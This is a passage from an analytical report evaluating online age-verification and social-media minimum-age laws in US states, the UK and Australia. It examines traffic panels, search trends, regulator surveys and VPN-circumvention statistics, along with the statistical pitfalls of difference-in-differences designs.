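Between periods 1 and 2, the early state loses 10 hours and the late state loses none, so difference-in-differences correctly gives an effect of −10. Between periods 2 and 3, the late state adopts its law and loses 10 hours. But the early state also loses 10 hours, because the effect of its own law is still growing. Comparing the two changes gives (90 − 100) − (80 − 90) = 0, so the late state's law seems to have had no effect.

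The standard regression, called two-way fixed effects, adjusts for each state's usual level and for changes common to all states. In this example it averages the two comparisons and gives −5, although the true effects were drops of 10, 20 and 10. The error increases as the early law's effect grows. If that effect had grown to 30 instead of 20, the second comparison would give +10, as if the late state's law had increased viewing. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021) set out the general result in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, and found this type of regression in 26 of the 100 most cited articles that the *American Economic Review* published between 2015 and 2019. The method is sound if the effect is the same everywhere and never changes, which is rarely plausible.

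Under the adult-site laws, total viewing fell by 0.21 minutes per device per week in the first month after a block and by 0.50 minutes in the second, relative to the comparison states.

Analysts can fix this by comparing a newly restricted place only with places that are not yet restricted. Comparisons with already restricted places are known as "forbidden comparisons", a term that *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) also uses. In the example, the analyst keeps the first comparison and drops the second. The two states alone then can't be used to estimate effects in period 3, because both have laws by then. If a third state never passes a law and stays at 100, the analyst can recover all three true effects.

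The analyst also has to choose whether to compare adopting states with states that never adopt a law or with states that adopt one later. States that never adopt may differ in politics or religion from those that do. Later adopters are probably more similar, but their residents may react to the news before their own law starts, and such states run out as the laws spread.

### The stacked design, step by step

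Brown and colleagues build this repair into what they call a stacked difference-in-differences design. It works as follows.

1. Take one restricted state, such as Utah, which Pornhub blocked on 1 May 2023, and cut out a window from 16 weeks before the block to eight weeks after it.
2. Add the devices in states that Pornhub had not blocked by the end of that window. Arkansas qualifies as a comparison for Utah, because its block came on 28 July. Louisiana does not, because its law had started in January.
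3. Do the same for each of the 15 states with at least two months of data after the start. For Louisiana, where Pornhub never left, use the date of the law.
4. Put the 15 sets of data into one long table and run a single regression on it. Within each set, the regression adjusts for how much each device usually views and for whatever happened to all devices in a given calendar week.
5. Compare the second month after the block with the last four weeks before it.

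A device in a state that never had a block serves as a comparison in many of the sets. The comparisons never include devices in states that already have restrictions, so a law whose effect is still changing cannot distort the estimate for the next state.

The design depends on getting the dates right, which is difficult for Texas. The state's law, which a federal court had suspended, became enforceable in November 2023, but Pornhub did not block Texas until 14 March 2024. The researchers therefore count Texas as unrestricted when they study Montana and North Carolina, which Pornhub blocked at the end of December 2023. If smaller sites began checking ages in Texas during the weeks being compared, viewing fell there too, and the estimated effect in the other two states is too small. The Georgia Tech researchers found such spillover, with age-checking software on more than 500 websites they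 loaded from New York, which had no such law in 2025.

### Where 100 hours of viewing went

Before the blocks, an average device in the restricted states spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 largest adult sites. Brown and colleagues classified each of the 25 as compliant or non-compliant and estimated how the time on each type changed. Rounded to 100 hours of earlier viewing, the result is:

| | Hours |
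|---|---|
| Non-compliance: already on sites that never restricted access | 50 |
| Circumvention: still on the restricted sites, mainly through VPNs | 30 |
| Substitution: moved from restricted to non-compliant sites | 10 |
| Stopped: no longer on adult sites | 10 |

People watching different parts of this would report very different effects. Suppose for simplicity that every complying site blocked the state completely.

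| What the observer counts | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic to the blocking sites from internet addresses in the state | 50 | 0 | −100% |
| Time that residents really spend on those sites, VPNs included | 50 | 30 | −40% |
| Time that residents spend on all adult sites | 100 | 90 | −10% |

All three figures are correct, but only the last measures the law's effect on viewing. Websites and legislators usually have a figure close to the first. Companies that comply have reported traffic falls of 80% or more, but they cannot distinguish a visitor who gave up from one who used a VPN to appear to be in Toronto. They also have no data on visitors who went to XVideos, which would see its own traffic rise.

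Counting by internet address also inflates the count in the comparison group, because VPN traffic appears to come from unrestricted states. If an analyst compared one restricted state with one neighbour of the same size, and every VPN user were routed through that neighbour, the analyst would estimate a loss of 80 hours from a starting level of 50.

The 10% is an estimate. Across all adult sites, including the thousands outside the top 25, viewing fell by 0.50 minutes from 6.34, or about 8%, with a margin of error from roughly 5% to 11%. The 8% depends somewhat on treating the last month before each block as normal. Relative to the comparison states, viewing in the restricted states had been about 0.13 minutes lower in the three months before that month. This difference could easily be due to chance, but measuring against the average of all 16 weeks before each block would reduce the estimated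 fall to about 6%.

### How much of the remainder was VPN use

The 30 hours are the least certain part of the split, because Brown and colleagues count as circumvention all the time that people still spent on sites with restrictions, even if an adult had legally passed an age check. They argue that this hardly matters because Pornhub, which accounts for the vast majority of time on compliant sites, blocked people outright.

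By the researchers' own figures, Pornhub accounted for only 1.40 of the 2.39 weekly minutes spent on compliant sites, or 59%. After the blocks, time on Pornhub fell by more than half, to about 0.64 minutes, while time on the other compliant sites fell by only about a fifth, to 0.77. People may have used VPNs more readily for the smaller sites, but it seems likelier that some of those sites offered checks that adults could pass, or began to comply late. The researchers identified compliant sites first from news reports and then from their own visits in May 2026, more than a year after the data end, so they may have classed a site as compliant during months when anyone could still open it.

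VPNs remain the best explanation for the time spent on Pornhub itself, about 14 of every 100 hours. VPN use probably accounts for between 14 and 30 of every 100 hours. This uncertainty does not affect the estimate that total viewing fell by about a tenth.

The split also gives a rough idea of what a stricter law could achieve. Utah has passed one that requires adult sites to verify ages even when users hide their location. The state has suspended it for Pornhub's parent company while a lawsuit continues (Cabrera, 2026, *Utah won't enforce new VPN rules for Pornhub's parent company*), and a federal judge has temporarily blocked part of it (KSL, *Judge temporarily blocks Utah's new age verification law in Pornhub lawsuit*). People who left the restricted sites without using a VPN split about evenly between stopping and moving to other sites. If the rule ended all 30 hours of circumvention and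 VPN users split the same way, 15 more hours would disappear and total viewing would be down by 25%. The real drop would probably be smaller, since people who went to the trouble of using a VPN are presumably keener to keep watching. The other 75 hours would be on sites that ignore the law, and only enforcement against those sites could reduce them.

### What search data add

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is in each state. It estimated what searches would have been without the laws, using a form of synthetic control adapted to many states with different start dates. The researchers published their plan before most of the laws began. Over the first three months of a law, searches for Pornhub were 51% lower than the model predicted without one. Searches for XVideos were 48.1%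 higher, searches for "vpn" 23.6% higher and searches for "porn" 4.3% higher.

The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), gives the same figures for the first three terms. Another version of the preprint reports a 46.6% fall for Pornhub and a 34.2% rise for VPNs. The direction of the changes is well established, but the size of the VPN increase is not. Lang and colleagues also repeated the analysis in about 800 ways for each term, varying the start date, the method and the states included. The VPN estimate was positive in 81% of these runs, and the estimates for the other three terms had the expected sign in at least 98%. All the exceptions came from runs that dated the restriction from the day a state passed its law, before anything had changed for users.

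The 48.1% rise in searches for XVideos made up for only about a third of the 51% fall in searches for Pornhub, because Pornhub started with about three times as many searches. If Pornhub had 300 searches and XVideos had 100, Pornhub lost about 153 and XVideos gained about 48.

In *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* (2025), Ford, an economist at the Washington think tank Phoenix Center, applied difference-in-differences to data from the same source up to September 2025. He found that searches for "VPN" rose by about 47% in the week of the block and stayed higher for about 20 weeks before fading. Searches for "free porn" rose by about 30% and remained about 25% higher. His VPN figure is larger than Lang and colleagues' mainly because it describes the peak week, while theirs is an average over three months.

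A decline in VPN searches is weak evidence that people stopped using VPNs. Someone who installs one in May may use it for years without searching again, and someone who already had one never needs to search. Lang and colleagues conclude that people adapted mainly by moving to sites without checks. But in the Comscore panel, three times as many hours stayed on restricted sites as moved elsewhere. Part of the contradiction comes from comparing percentage changes in searches for VPNs and for sites, which can't be converted into hours. If only the 14 hours on Pornhub are clearly VPN use, VPNs and moving to other sites accounted for similar amounts of time.

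Google Trends has other limits. It reports popularity on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is the peak for that term in that place and period, so researchers cannot add up the scores for different terms or turn them into visits. It misses people who type a web address or use a bookmark. Google also locates searchers by internet address, so VPN users in the state can appear to be elsewhere. Some people who search for "pornhub" after a block only want to know why the site is unavailable.

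Lang and colleagues found that searches closely tracked visits, with correlations of 0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos. But they used worldwide figures over five years, and the relationship may not hold when a site is blocked, because people can keep searching for a site they can no longer open.

Louisiana's search data may be the most useful, because Pornhub stayed open there to adults who passed an age check. The state's system gave the site no information except that the visitor was old enough. Searches for Pornhub still fell by about 36 points on Google's scale, compared with 34 across all the restricted states. VPN searches in Louisiana jumped when the law began, but the rise soon faded. Judging by searches, a relatively private age check put adults off about as much as a complete block did.

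### What the panel cannot show

Comscore does not record visits in private browsing modes, such as Chrome's Incognito, which many people presumably use for these sites. Private browsing leaves the internet address unchanged, so it does not get around a block. It would distort the estimates only if people in restricted states began to use it more, perhaps out of general wariness. Brown and colleagues found no increase in visits to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy, which is indirect evidence that private browsing did not increase either.

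About 87% of the devices in the panel are computers, whereas Pornhub says that 92% of its US visits come from mobile devices. This mismatch is less serious than it sounds because phones and tablets account for more than half of the panel's recorded viewing time. A bigger concern is that the panel tracks devices, not people, so someone who finds Pornhub blocked on a laptop and opens it through a VPN on an unmonitored phone appears to have stopped visiting the site.

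"Stopped" also covers only what Comscore defines as adult websites, which excludes Reddit and OnlyFans. Time on TikTok and Reddit seems to have risen after the blocks, although the estimates are imprecise. The estimated changes on TikTok, Reddit and X add up to less than half of the drop in time on adult sites. Because the data cover only the eight weeks after each state's block, they don't show whether people returned later or whether more of them gave up.

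The most important gap is that the panel contains only adults, and these laws exist to protect children.

### Two readings of the 10%

Someone who thinks the laws failed can point out that nine-tenths of the viewing continued. Adults lost lawful access to the largest site or had to hide their location to keep using it. Some viewing also moved to sites that ignore the law and may moderate their content less.

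Ford takes this view and tries to quantify it by weighing the harm that the law spares minors against the benefit that adults lose. There are far more adults than teenagers, and he assumes that a larger share of adults watch pornography. If one deterred adult loses as much as one deterred minor gains, he calculates, the law is worthwhile only if it deters minors at more than 25 times the rate of adults. The threshold is lower if exposure harms a child more than a block inconveniences an adult. If the harm is 20 times as great, the law needs to deter minors only 1.25 times as often as adults. Ford has no data on how often the law deters either group, so he uses surveys of VPN use, which is higher among the young. He appears to treat higher VPN use as a sign of more deterrence, when it should mean less.

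Someone who thinks the laws did some good can point out that half of the 100 hours were on sites that never restricted anyone, so the restrictions could not have ended them. The sites that did restrict access lost 10 of their 50 hours, or a fifth. The people who stopped were those deterred by a modest obstacle. Many children may be like them, especially younger ones who come across a site by accident or out of curiosity and have no reason to install a VPN.

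Hours of viewing are a poor test of this second argument because a minority of devices account for most of the time. Among devices that visited adult sites at all, the heaviest third averaged 37 minutes a week and the lightest third about eight seconds. The lighter two-thirds together account for only about 5% of the time, so if all of them had stopped completely, total viewing would have fallen by only about 5% and the law would still look like a failure. Brown and colleagues measured a larger fall than that, so some heavy users must have cut back too. The share of devices that visited any adult site in a given month would better measure the effect on casual visitors, but the researchers report effects only in minutes.

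There are two indirect clues about minors, and they conflict. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, and teenagers may behave like the younger group. But viewing on computers fell more in households with children than in those without. This could mean that children stopped viewing on the family computer, or equally that parents did not want to install a VPN on a shared computer. Both differences are statistically significant at the 5% level, the first only barely, but the researchers compared many groups, which makes chance findings more likely.

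## Age checks under the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act

The British evidence on age checks covers children, whom the US panel left out. But it lacks a good comparison, because the UK's main age-check duties began nationwide on a single day, 25 July 2025.

### What the Act requires, and of whom

The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, describes duties that began in two stages. Since January 2025, sites that publish their own pornography have had to check visitors' ages. In July 2025 a similar duty began for "user-to-user" services, where people see what other users post, such as social networks and many video sites. If children are likely to use such a service, and it allows pornography or material on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, it must use "highly effective" age checks to keep under-18s away from that material. Face scans,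 photo ID and credit cards can qualify, but typing in a date of birth can't. The Act doesn't require age checks from services that ban all such material, and search engines only have to minimise children's exposure to it.

Ofcom also said that success for adult sites would mean checks that prevent children from reaching pornography, so that they spend less time on these sites and encounter pornography there less often. This tests access and use on the chain from rule to harm. It leaves out what children come across on social media and doesn't specify a baseline for "less".

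Most of the 2026 figures come from that report and from a companion study of children's devices, Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement* (2026).

| Link | What Ofcom measured | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | the 100 most popular adult sites that have age checks | Ofcom's own checks, August 2025 and June 2026 | 41, then 64 |
| Access | children aged 8 to 14 who opened an adult site without checks | tracking software on the devices of 701 children, October 2025 to March 2026 | 4% in a month |
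| Use | daily visitors to 58 adult sites | estimates by the traffic firm Similarweb, April 2025 to January 2026 | sharp fall on sites with checks, little overall change on the rest |
| Harm | children aged 11 to 17 who recalled harmful content in the past four weeks | online surveys of 1,396 children in spring 2025 and 1,625 in late 2025 | 70%, then 73% |

### Sites and their visitors

Of the top 100 adult sites, 64 had age checks, ten blocked British visitors, and 26 showed pornography to anyone. The ten most popular sites all had checks. But the top 100 receive only about a fifth of British visitors to adult sites, and checks are much rarer among smaller sites.

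The restriction also affects the number of top-100 sites with checks, which has been falling since January 2026 because sites without checks have become more popular. A site that adds a check tends to lose visitors and may drop out of the top 100, and a site without checks can take its place. The number can therefore fall even if no site removes its checks. Researchers could avoid this by following a fixed list of the sites that were most popular before July 2025.

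By July 2026 Ofcom had opened 23 investigations covering 88 adult sites, and 73% of those sites had added checks or blocked British visitors. It had also fined seven providers a total of £4.38 million. In September it fined another provider £730,000, although the site had added checks by then (Ofcom 2026). That month it also began investigating whether Pornhub's owner, Aylo, had complied (Ofcom 2026). The 73% is more informative than the number of fines or investigations, which measure Ofcom's effort. It suggests that sites respond when Ofcom pursues them, although some would probably have complied anyway.

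One large adult site reported 77% fewer UK visits, while Ofcom estimated that visits to adult sites generally fell by about a third, according to Tom's Guide's *Age checks in the UK result in a 77% decrease in visits*. As in the US, the site's figure doesn't account for users who switched to other sites or got around the checks. Ofcom acknowledges that its estimates, which come from Similarweb, also miss some VPN use. Ofcom also examined 17 sites without checks and found that ten gained visitors, including one that went from nearly 10,000 a day to about 25,000.

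### What children did

In the device study, 54 of the 701 children (8%) opened an adult site during their 28 days of tracking. About half of those 54 opened only sites with age checks. Ofcom called the checks "an effective deterrent", partly because 65% of the visits lasted less than ten seconds.

Short visits are weak evidence that age checks deterred children, because visits to sites without checks were short too. On the two most visited sites without checks, 58% and 75% of visits lasted less than ten seconds, compared with 41% on Pornhub, whose check covered the whole front page for most of the study. Children who hop between sites or open an advert by accident make short visits whether or not there is a check.

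Ofcom also left one child out of most of its totals because that child accounted for more than half of the time the children spent on adult sites. This is reasonable for describing a typical child, but it changes where most of the exposure appears to have occurred. Sites without age checks account for about 24% of the time if that child is excluded and more than 60% if the child is included, because all of that child's viewing was on those sites.

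Ofcom had run an earlier phase of the study before the checks, but it doesn't compare the two panels because it changed how it recruited and screened participants. Five children visited adult sites in both phases. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy went from using only Pornhub to trying 25 sites. This group can't be used to estimate how many children the checks deterred, because it excludes any child who gave up adult sites after July 2025.

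The study also misses some circumvention because its tracking software, unlike that of Comscore's program in the US, switches off when a child turns on a personal VPN on an iPhone or iPad. The study stops at age 14, and the share of children who visited rose with age, from 5% of 8- and 9-year-olds to 13% of 13- and 14-year-olds.

### What children say they saw

In samples of this size, chance could easily produce the difference between 70% and 73%. The surveys don't show that harmful content became more common, but they make a large fall unlikely. The measure is too broad to test age checks, because it includes bullying and other content that the Act doesn't require services to put behind a check. In the same surveys, the share of children who had seen something online that upset them, scared them or made them uncomfortable fell from 29% to 24%. Both measures rely on memory, and publicity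 about the law may have changed what children noticed or were willing to mention.

BMG Research surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 for the UK government in late May 2026 (*Children's circumvention behaviours online*, 2026). Of the 13- to 17-year-olds, 16% said they had seen explicit sexual content in the previous three months. Among children who had seen such content, 40% had come across it while scrolling and 25% while searching for it. Checks on adult sites can do little about pornography that appears in a social media feed.

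### How to read a rise in VPN use

Ofcom has published two sets of figures on how VPN use changed after the age checks began. The first used data from the app-analysis firm Apptopia, according to TechRadar's *Ofcom weighs "further action" on VPNs following Online Safety Act*. According to BMG Research's summary, those figures showed daily users of VPN apps doubling to about 1.5 million after the checks began, then falling to 900,000 by November. In July 2026 Ofcom replaced them with Similarweb estimates, which put daily users at 1.2 million before 25 July 2025 and 2.2 million since. The old figures imply that about four-fifths of the increase disappeared within four months, while the new ones imply that a million extra users remain.

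Both figures are estimates for mobile apps, so they leave out VPNs on computers. They also can't show who the users were or what they were doing.

| Question | Data that could answer it |
|---|---|
| How large was the rise? | one supplier's counts for phones and computers, in the UK and in similar countries |
| How long did it last? | the same counts for at least a year, with no change of method |
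| Were the new users adults or children? | the same survey question before and after July 2025, or a device panel with known ages |
| What did they use VPNs for? | a device panel that records which sites people open while a VPN is on |

Surveys of children come closest to answering the question about age, but their results vary widely. Ofcom found that 25% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN in the six months to March 2026. In November 2025, Childnet's *Young people's use of VPNs* (2025) found that 21% of 8- to 17-year-olds had used one. *New data shows no rise in children's VPN use* (Freeman-Tayler, 2025) reported that 8% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used one in the past year.

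Measuring a rise takes more than one survey. Freeman-Tayler's repeated survey for the online-safety organisation Internet Matters found no significant change over two years. But with 1,000 children in each round, it would usually miss a rise from 8% to 10%. The UK has roughly seven million children in the surveyed age group, so such a rise would mean about 140,000 more child users.

Parents reported more of a change. In Ofcom's October 2025 survey of 1,521 parents, 4% said that their child had started using a VPN in the previous three months. In the BMG survey, 54% of children who had used a VPN said they had started within the past year. Their starting dates don't cluster around July, which weakens the case that they were reacting to the checks. About 5% of users started in each month of the half-year that includes July 2025, about 4% in each of the next five months, and 7% in the last month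 before the survey. Children also take up VPNs as they get older, with or without a new law. Adults probably make up most of the extra million, though children may be a sizeable minority.

Ofcom reports that 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds had used a VPN, while BMG Research found 31%. Ofcom's figure comes from a survey of people who said they had accessed online pornography, so it doesn't describe teenagers in general.

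BMG Research found that 22% of child VPN users wanted to use one to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games, which it calculates as 7% of all children. The trade body VPN Trust (2026), which has an interest in low numbers, cites lower figures of 3% from Ofcom, about 2% from Childnet and just over 1% from Internet Matters. The questions differed, and children may not want to admit to using VPNs for this.

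Children also avoid age checks in simpler ways. In the BMG survey, 39% had got round some kind of age check, most often a simple one such as a tick box or a date of birth, and 37% had chosen a site or app because it had no check. The US panel could be used to divide adults' viewing into circumvention, substitution and stopping, but the British data don't allow this for children.

### One start date for a whole country

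The UK's age checks took effect on a single date, 25 July, so a researcher can't separate their effect from that of anything else that changed that week. In England, for example, school summer holidays began within days of that date, which gave children more free time. A US researcher can compare 15 states with different start dates, so a coincidence in one state has a limited effect on the average.

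Ireland is the obvious candidate among countries that could serve as a comparison group, because it shares a language and much of its media with the UK. But its own age-check duties for video-sharing platforms took effect on 21 July 2025, four days before the British ones. Spillovers would also distort the comparison. British VPN users who connect through Dublin would be counted as Irish, which would exaggerate the effect. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 sites and found that some adult sites check ages whatever country the visitor is in, which makes the effect look smaller. A synthetic control built from several countries would reduce the problem of Ireland's own duties but not the spillovers.

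Comparing adult sites that have age checks with those that don't can overstate how many people stopped watching, because some visitors move from one group to the other. Ofcom plots the two groups together. Suppose each group starts with 100 visitors, and 40 people leave the sites with checks. Half of them stop watching and half move to the other group. The sites with checks lose 40 visitors and the others gain 20, so difference-in-differences gives −60, although only 20 people stopped. Using services unrelated to pornography as the comparison would avoid this problem, but their traffic may follow quite different trends.

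Researchers could also compare people just under 18 with people just over 18. If a gap in their use of adult sites appeared only after July 2025, the checks would be the most likely cause. The gap would understate the total effect, because checks deter some 18-year-olds too. For example, services that use face scans often ask anyone who appears to be under about 21 for further proof. Sample size is another obstacle. The Ipsos iris audience panel, which Ofcom uses for older teenagers, had only about 128 people aged 15 to 17. With about 43 people in each year of age, a study could reliably detect only gaps of about 30 percentage points or more.

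No British study that compares the UK with another country, or people on either side of the age cut-off, has turned up among recent preprints, though one may exist elsewhere. Ofcom says its own sources are not intended to establish cause and effect.

### The same figures, for and against

Ofcom and other defenders of the Act point out that the ten biggest adult sites now check ages, that only 8% of younger children opened an adult site in a month, and that half of those children saw only age checks. They also cite surveys showing that few children use VPNs to get past the checks. In their view, the remaining problem is sites that ignore the law, and the response to Ofcom's investigations suggests that enforcement can reduce it.

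Critics can cite the same study, in which 47% of the adult sites that children opened had no check or block. They can also point out that recalled exposure to harmful content did not fall, and cite what adults have given up. The 32 services in Ofcom's sample completed over 69 million age checks between July and December 2025. A breach at a contractor for the chat service Discord may have exposed about 70,000 users' ID photos, which the contractor held for age-check appeals. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that governments may try to make checks effective by banning VPNs and other privacy tools, which would limit people's access to information and their anonymity.

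Much of this disagreement is about whether to judge each site or the whole market. Ofcom concludes that well-run checks work on individual sites but not yet across the sector, because users move to sites without them. The evidence is stronger for the sector-wide conclusion, because Ofcom observed children moving to unchecked sites but has no reliable estimate of how many would have visited adult sites without the law.

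The government plans to bar under-16s from certain social media services from spring 2027, as Australia has done since December 2025. Ofcom already runs surveys and device tracking, so if it keeps its methods unchanged, it will at least have a usable baseline from before the ban.

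## Australia's minimum age for social media accounts

Australia's regulator surveyed children just before the country barred under-16s from holding social media accounts, and surveyed several hundred of them again three months later. Ofcom could make that before-and-after comparison for only five children who visited adult sites, so Australia has much better evidence of how individual children responded. Like the UK, though, it lacks a good comparison group.

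### What the law requires, and the first figures

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required certain platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, considers that the duty covers Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. It does not cover messaging services such as WhatsApp or games such as Roblox. Platforms that break the rule face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. There is no penalty for children or parents.

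The duty is about accounts, so a 12-year-old may still watch YouTube without logging in, and account holding and use need separate measures.

In January 2026 the government reported, as a first sign of success, that platforms had deactivated about 4.7 million accounts. Evaluators call these deactivations an output, meaning something a policy directly delivers. An outcome is a change that follows if the outputs work as intended, such as children spending less time on the platforms.

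Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so the 4.7 million deactivated accounts can't be a count of children who lost access. According to eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), which reports the survey of children before and after the ban, these children had about 136 recently used accounts per 100 children before the ban, counting at most one per platform for each child. That is about 2.7 million accounts nationwide. Three months after the ban began, they had about 110 per 100, or 2.2 million. So children seem to have lost about half a million accounts they were using, roughly a ninth of the number deactivated. The rest were presumably dormant accounts, second accounts on the same platform, accounts of younger children or of adults mistaken for children, and accounts that children soon replaced.

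Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in December 2026 that it had barred access to 1,536,000 under-16 accounts in the law's first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). The survey implies that children were using fewer than half that many Facebook and Instagram accounts before the ban. A running total counts a child again each time she opens a new account and loses it, so it grows faster when circumvention is common.

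### The same children, three months on

eSafety's first survey ran in November and December 2025 and its second in March and April 2026. The second covered 1,021 children and one parent of each, and the results describe the 803 children who were still under 16.

| | Had an account, before | Had an account, after | Used it, before | Used it, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% | 85.9% | 81.5% |
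| YouTube | 33.2% | 23.3% | 78.0% | 73.6% |
| TikTok | 28.2% | 21.7% | 35.8% | 34.6% |
| Snapchat | 28.6% | 23.3% | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Instagram | 21.6% | 19.3% | 26.4% | 25.5% |

Account holding fell by a fifth and social media use by a twentieth. eSafety described the fall in account holding as modest but statistically significant. The 81.5% figure for use mostly reflects YouTube, which many children watch without an account, so it does not measure how many platforms broke the law.

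Individual children's answers show why the two measures diverge. Of every 100 children, 52 had an account before the ban. Three months later, 37 of them still had one and 13 did not. The other two are due to unclear answers and rounding. Another five children had gained an account by then. Of the 13 who no longer had one, ten still used the platforms and three had not used any for four weeks.

A child without an account could be watching TikTok videos as a guest, unable to post or exchange messages, or using a brother's account with full access. eSafety did not separate the two.

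The survey also cannot show whether children spent less time on the platforms, the first outcome the law is supposed to produce, because eSafety did not ask about time spent before the ban. At three months, children reported an average of 2 hours 9 minutes of social media on a school day and nearly four hours on a weekend day. eSafety did ask how often they used social media both before the ban and at three months, and about three in five said at least daily each time.

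Other things besides the law changed between the surveys. The children were about four months older in the second survey, and older children use social media more, so account holding would probably have risen a little without the ban. The real effect may therefore be slightly larger than ten points. The first survey also ran at the end of the school year and into the summer holidays. eSafety suspects this is why children reported doing more homework in the second survey, and the season could just as easily have changed how they spent time online.

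### Why accounts survived

eSafety asked the 357 children who still had an account why they had been able to keep it. They answered for each platform and could give several reasons.

| Reason | Share of children |
|---|---|
| A platform had not yet asked them to verify their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or above | 37.1% |
| A platform's age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
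| They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped them get round the restriction | 10.9% |
| They opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| They used a VPN | 7.4% |

eSafety concludes that "platform inaction" was the main reason. The first row supports that. The second is harder to classify, because a false birth date is circumvention by the child, but eSafety had told platforms beforehand that a self-declared age was not enough. None of the rows proves non-compliance on its own. The law asks for reasonable steps, which some children will always evade, and eSafety states that the survey does not assess whether any platform met its duty.

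eSafety's separate compliance work found that some platforms invited children who had declared themselves underage to try an age check anyway, and some let them repeat the same check until they passed, according to EducationHQ's *Riddled with defects*. Mediaweek's *eSafety puts five social platforms on notice* (2026) reported that at the end of March eSafety was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and expected to decide on enforcement by the middle of the year.

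The low figure for VPN use is weak evidence of how children would respond to stricter enforcement, because a child who hasn't been asked her age has no reason to hide her location. If platforms begin to check ages properly, circumvention could rise even as fewer children hold accounts.

### Other services, including AI chatbots

Some children took up other services. Use of Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Use of the photo-sharing app BeReal rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, or from about two children in the sample to about 18. Use of Reddit, which is on the restricted list, also rose, from 6.1% to 9.4%. The share of children with a Reddit account stayed at 3.6%, so the new users were apparently reading without one.

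The share of children using messaging services at least daily also rose, from 40.5% to 52.3%, and the share playing online games every day rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. Children may have been replacing social media with messaging and games, but they also tend to message more as they get older, and eSafety acknowledges that it cannot distinguish a response to the law from ordinary fluctuation. Girls used messaging services more often without using social media less often, so their extra messaging looks more like an addition than a replacement.

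Children did not significantly change how often they used AI chatbots, assistants and companions. This makes a large move from social media to chatbots unlikely, whereas a rise would have been hard to interpret because chatbot use has been growing anyway. But most children had kept their access to social media, so they had little to replace. The question also grouped homework helpers with companion chatbots, so a shift from one to the other would not show up.

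### What parents knew

Among children who said they had recently used social media, the share whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Children may have become more secretive, or parents may have assumed that the law was keeping their children off social media. eSafety also suggests that publicity before the ban may have made parents unusually alert at the time of the first survey, so part of the increase may reflect a return to normal awareness. The increase appeared only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds.

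Whatever the cause, it makes parents' reports a poor measure of whether the ban is working. If eSafety had asked only parents, and counted a child as a user when the parent knew or thought so, it would have found that use fell from about 66% of all children to 56%. These figures include only children who said they used social media. The children's own answers show a fall from 86.2% to 83.6%, so roughly three-quarters of the apparent effect would have been reporting bias.

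eSafety's first survey after the ban relied on exactly this kind of evidence. eSafety's *Under the new age restrictions* (2026) describes children's experiences as reported by their parents, of whom it surveyed 898 about six weeks after the law took effect.

### How many teenagers stay off

Because the law binds only platforms, eSafety refers to children's "adherence" rather than "compliance". In *Why Bans Fail*, Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) estimated adherence by comparing age groups in a survey of 507 Australians aged 14 to 18, conducted in March and early April 2026. Among 14- and 15-year-olds, 63.8% had used a restricted platform in the past week, compared with 87.1% of those aged 16 to 18, to whom the age limit does not apply. If the younger group would have used the platforms at the same rate as the older group without the law, 73% of the expected users (63.8 ÷ 87.1) still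 used them and 27% stayed off.

The 27% estimate depends on an assumption about what the younger teenagers would have done without the ban. Bursztyn and colleagues tried a second assumption, using 300 American teenagers as a comparison group, and two more can be derived from their figures.

| Assumed use at ages 14 and 15 without the ban | Where the assumption comes from | Implied adherence |
|---|---|---|
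| 97.5% | Americans of the same age | 35% |
| 87.1% | Australians aged 16 to 18 | 27% |
| 81% | Australians aged 16 | 21% |
| about 74% | the Australian age trend, extended down to 14 and 15 | 14% |

American use is about as high at 14 as at 18, which suggests that younger Australians might have matched older ones. But eSafety followed the same children over time and saw use fall by only a twentieth, which points to the estimates in the lower rows. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, because eSafety surveyed younger children and asked about the past four weeks, which includes occasional users. All four estimates also count a 15-year-old who watches YouTube without an account as a failure of the ban, although the law allows this.

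Teenagers might also lie about breaking what they take to be a rule. Bursztyn and colleagues checked for this with a randomised response question, which hides each person's answer but reveals the group's average. In a simple version, everyone tosses a coin in private, says yes on heads regardless, and answers honestly on tails. If 82% say yes, about 50 points come from people who tossed heads. The other 32 points come from the 50% who tossed tails, which implies that 64% use the platforms. The technique gave 64.5%, almost the same as the direct question. The match is reassuring but not conclusive, since the paper notes that respondents often misunderstand the instructions.

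A smaller, later study found a similar result for accounts. Researchers at James Cook and Deakin universities surveyed 136 Australians aged 14 and 15 in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026). Of these, 57 had lost an account after the law took effect, but 105, or 77%, had kept or created at least one. Their daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024. With so few teenagers, the survey could easily have missed a moderate fall in use. The earlier group was also surveyed nearly two years before the ban began, so other changes in that time could have affected the comparison.

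### The pull of friends

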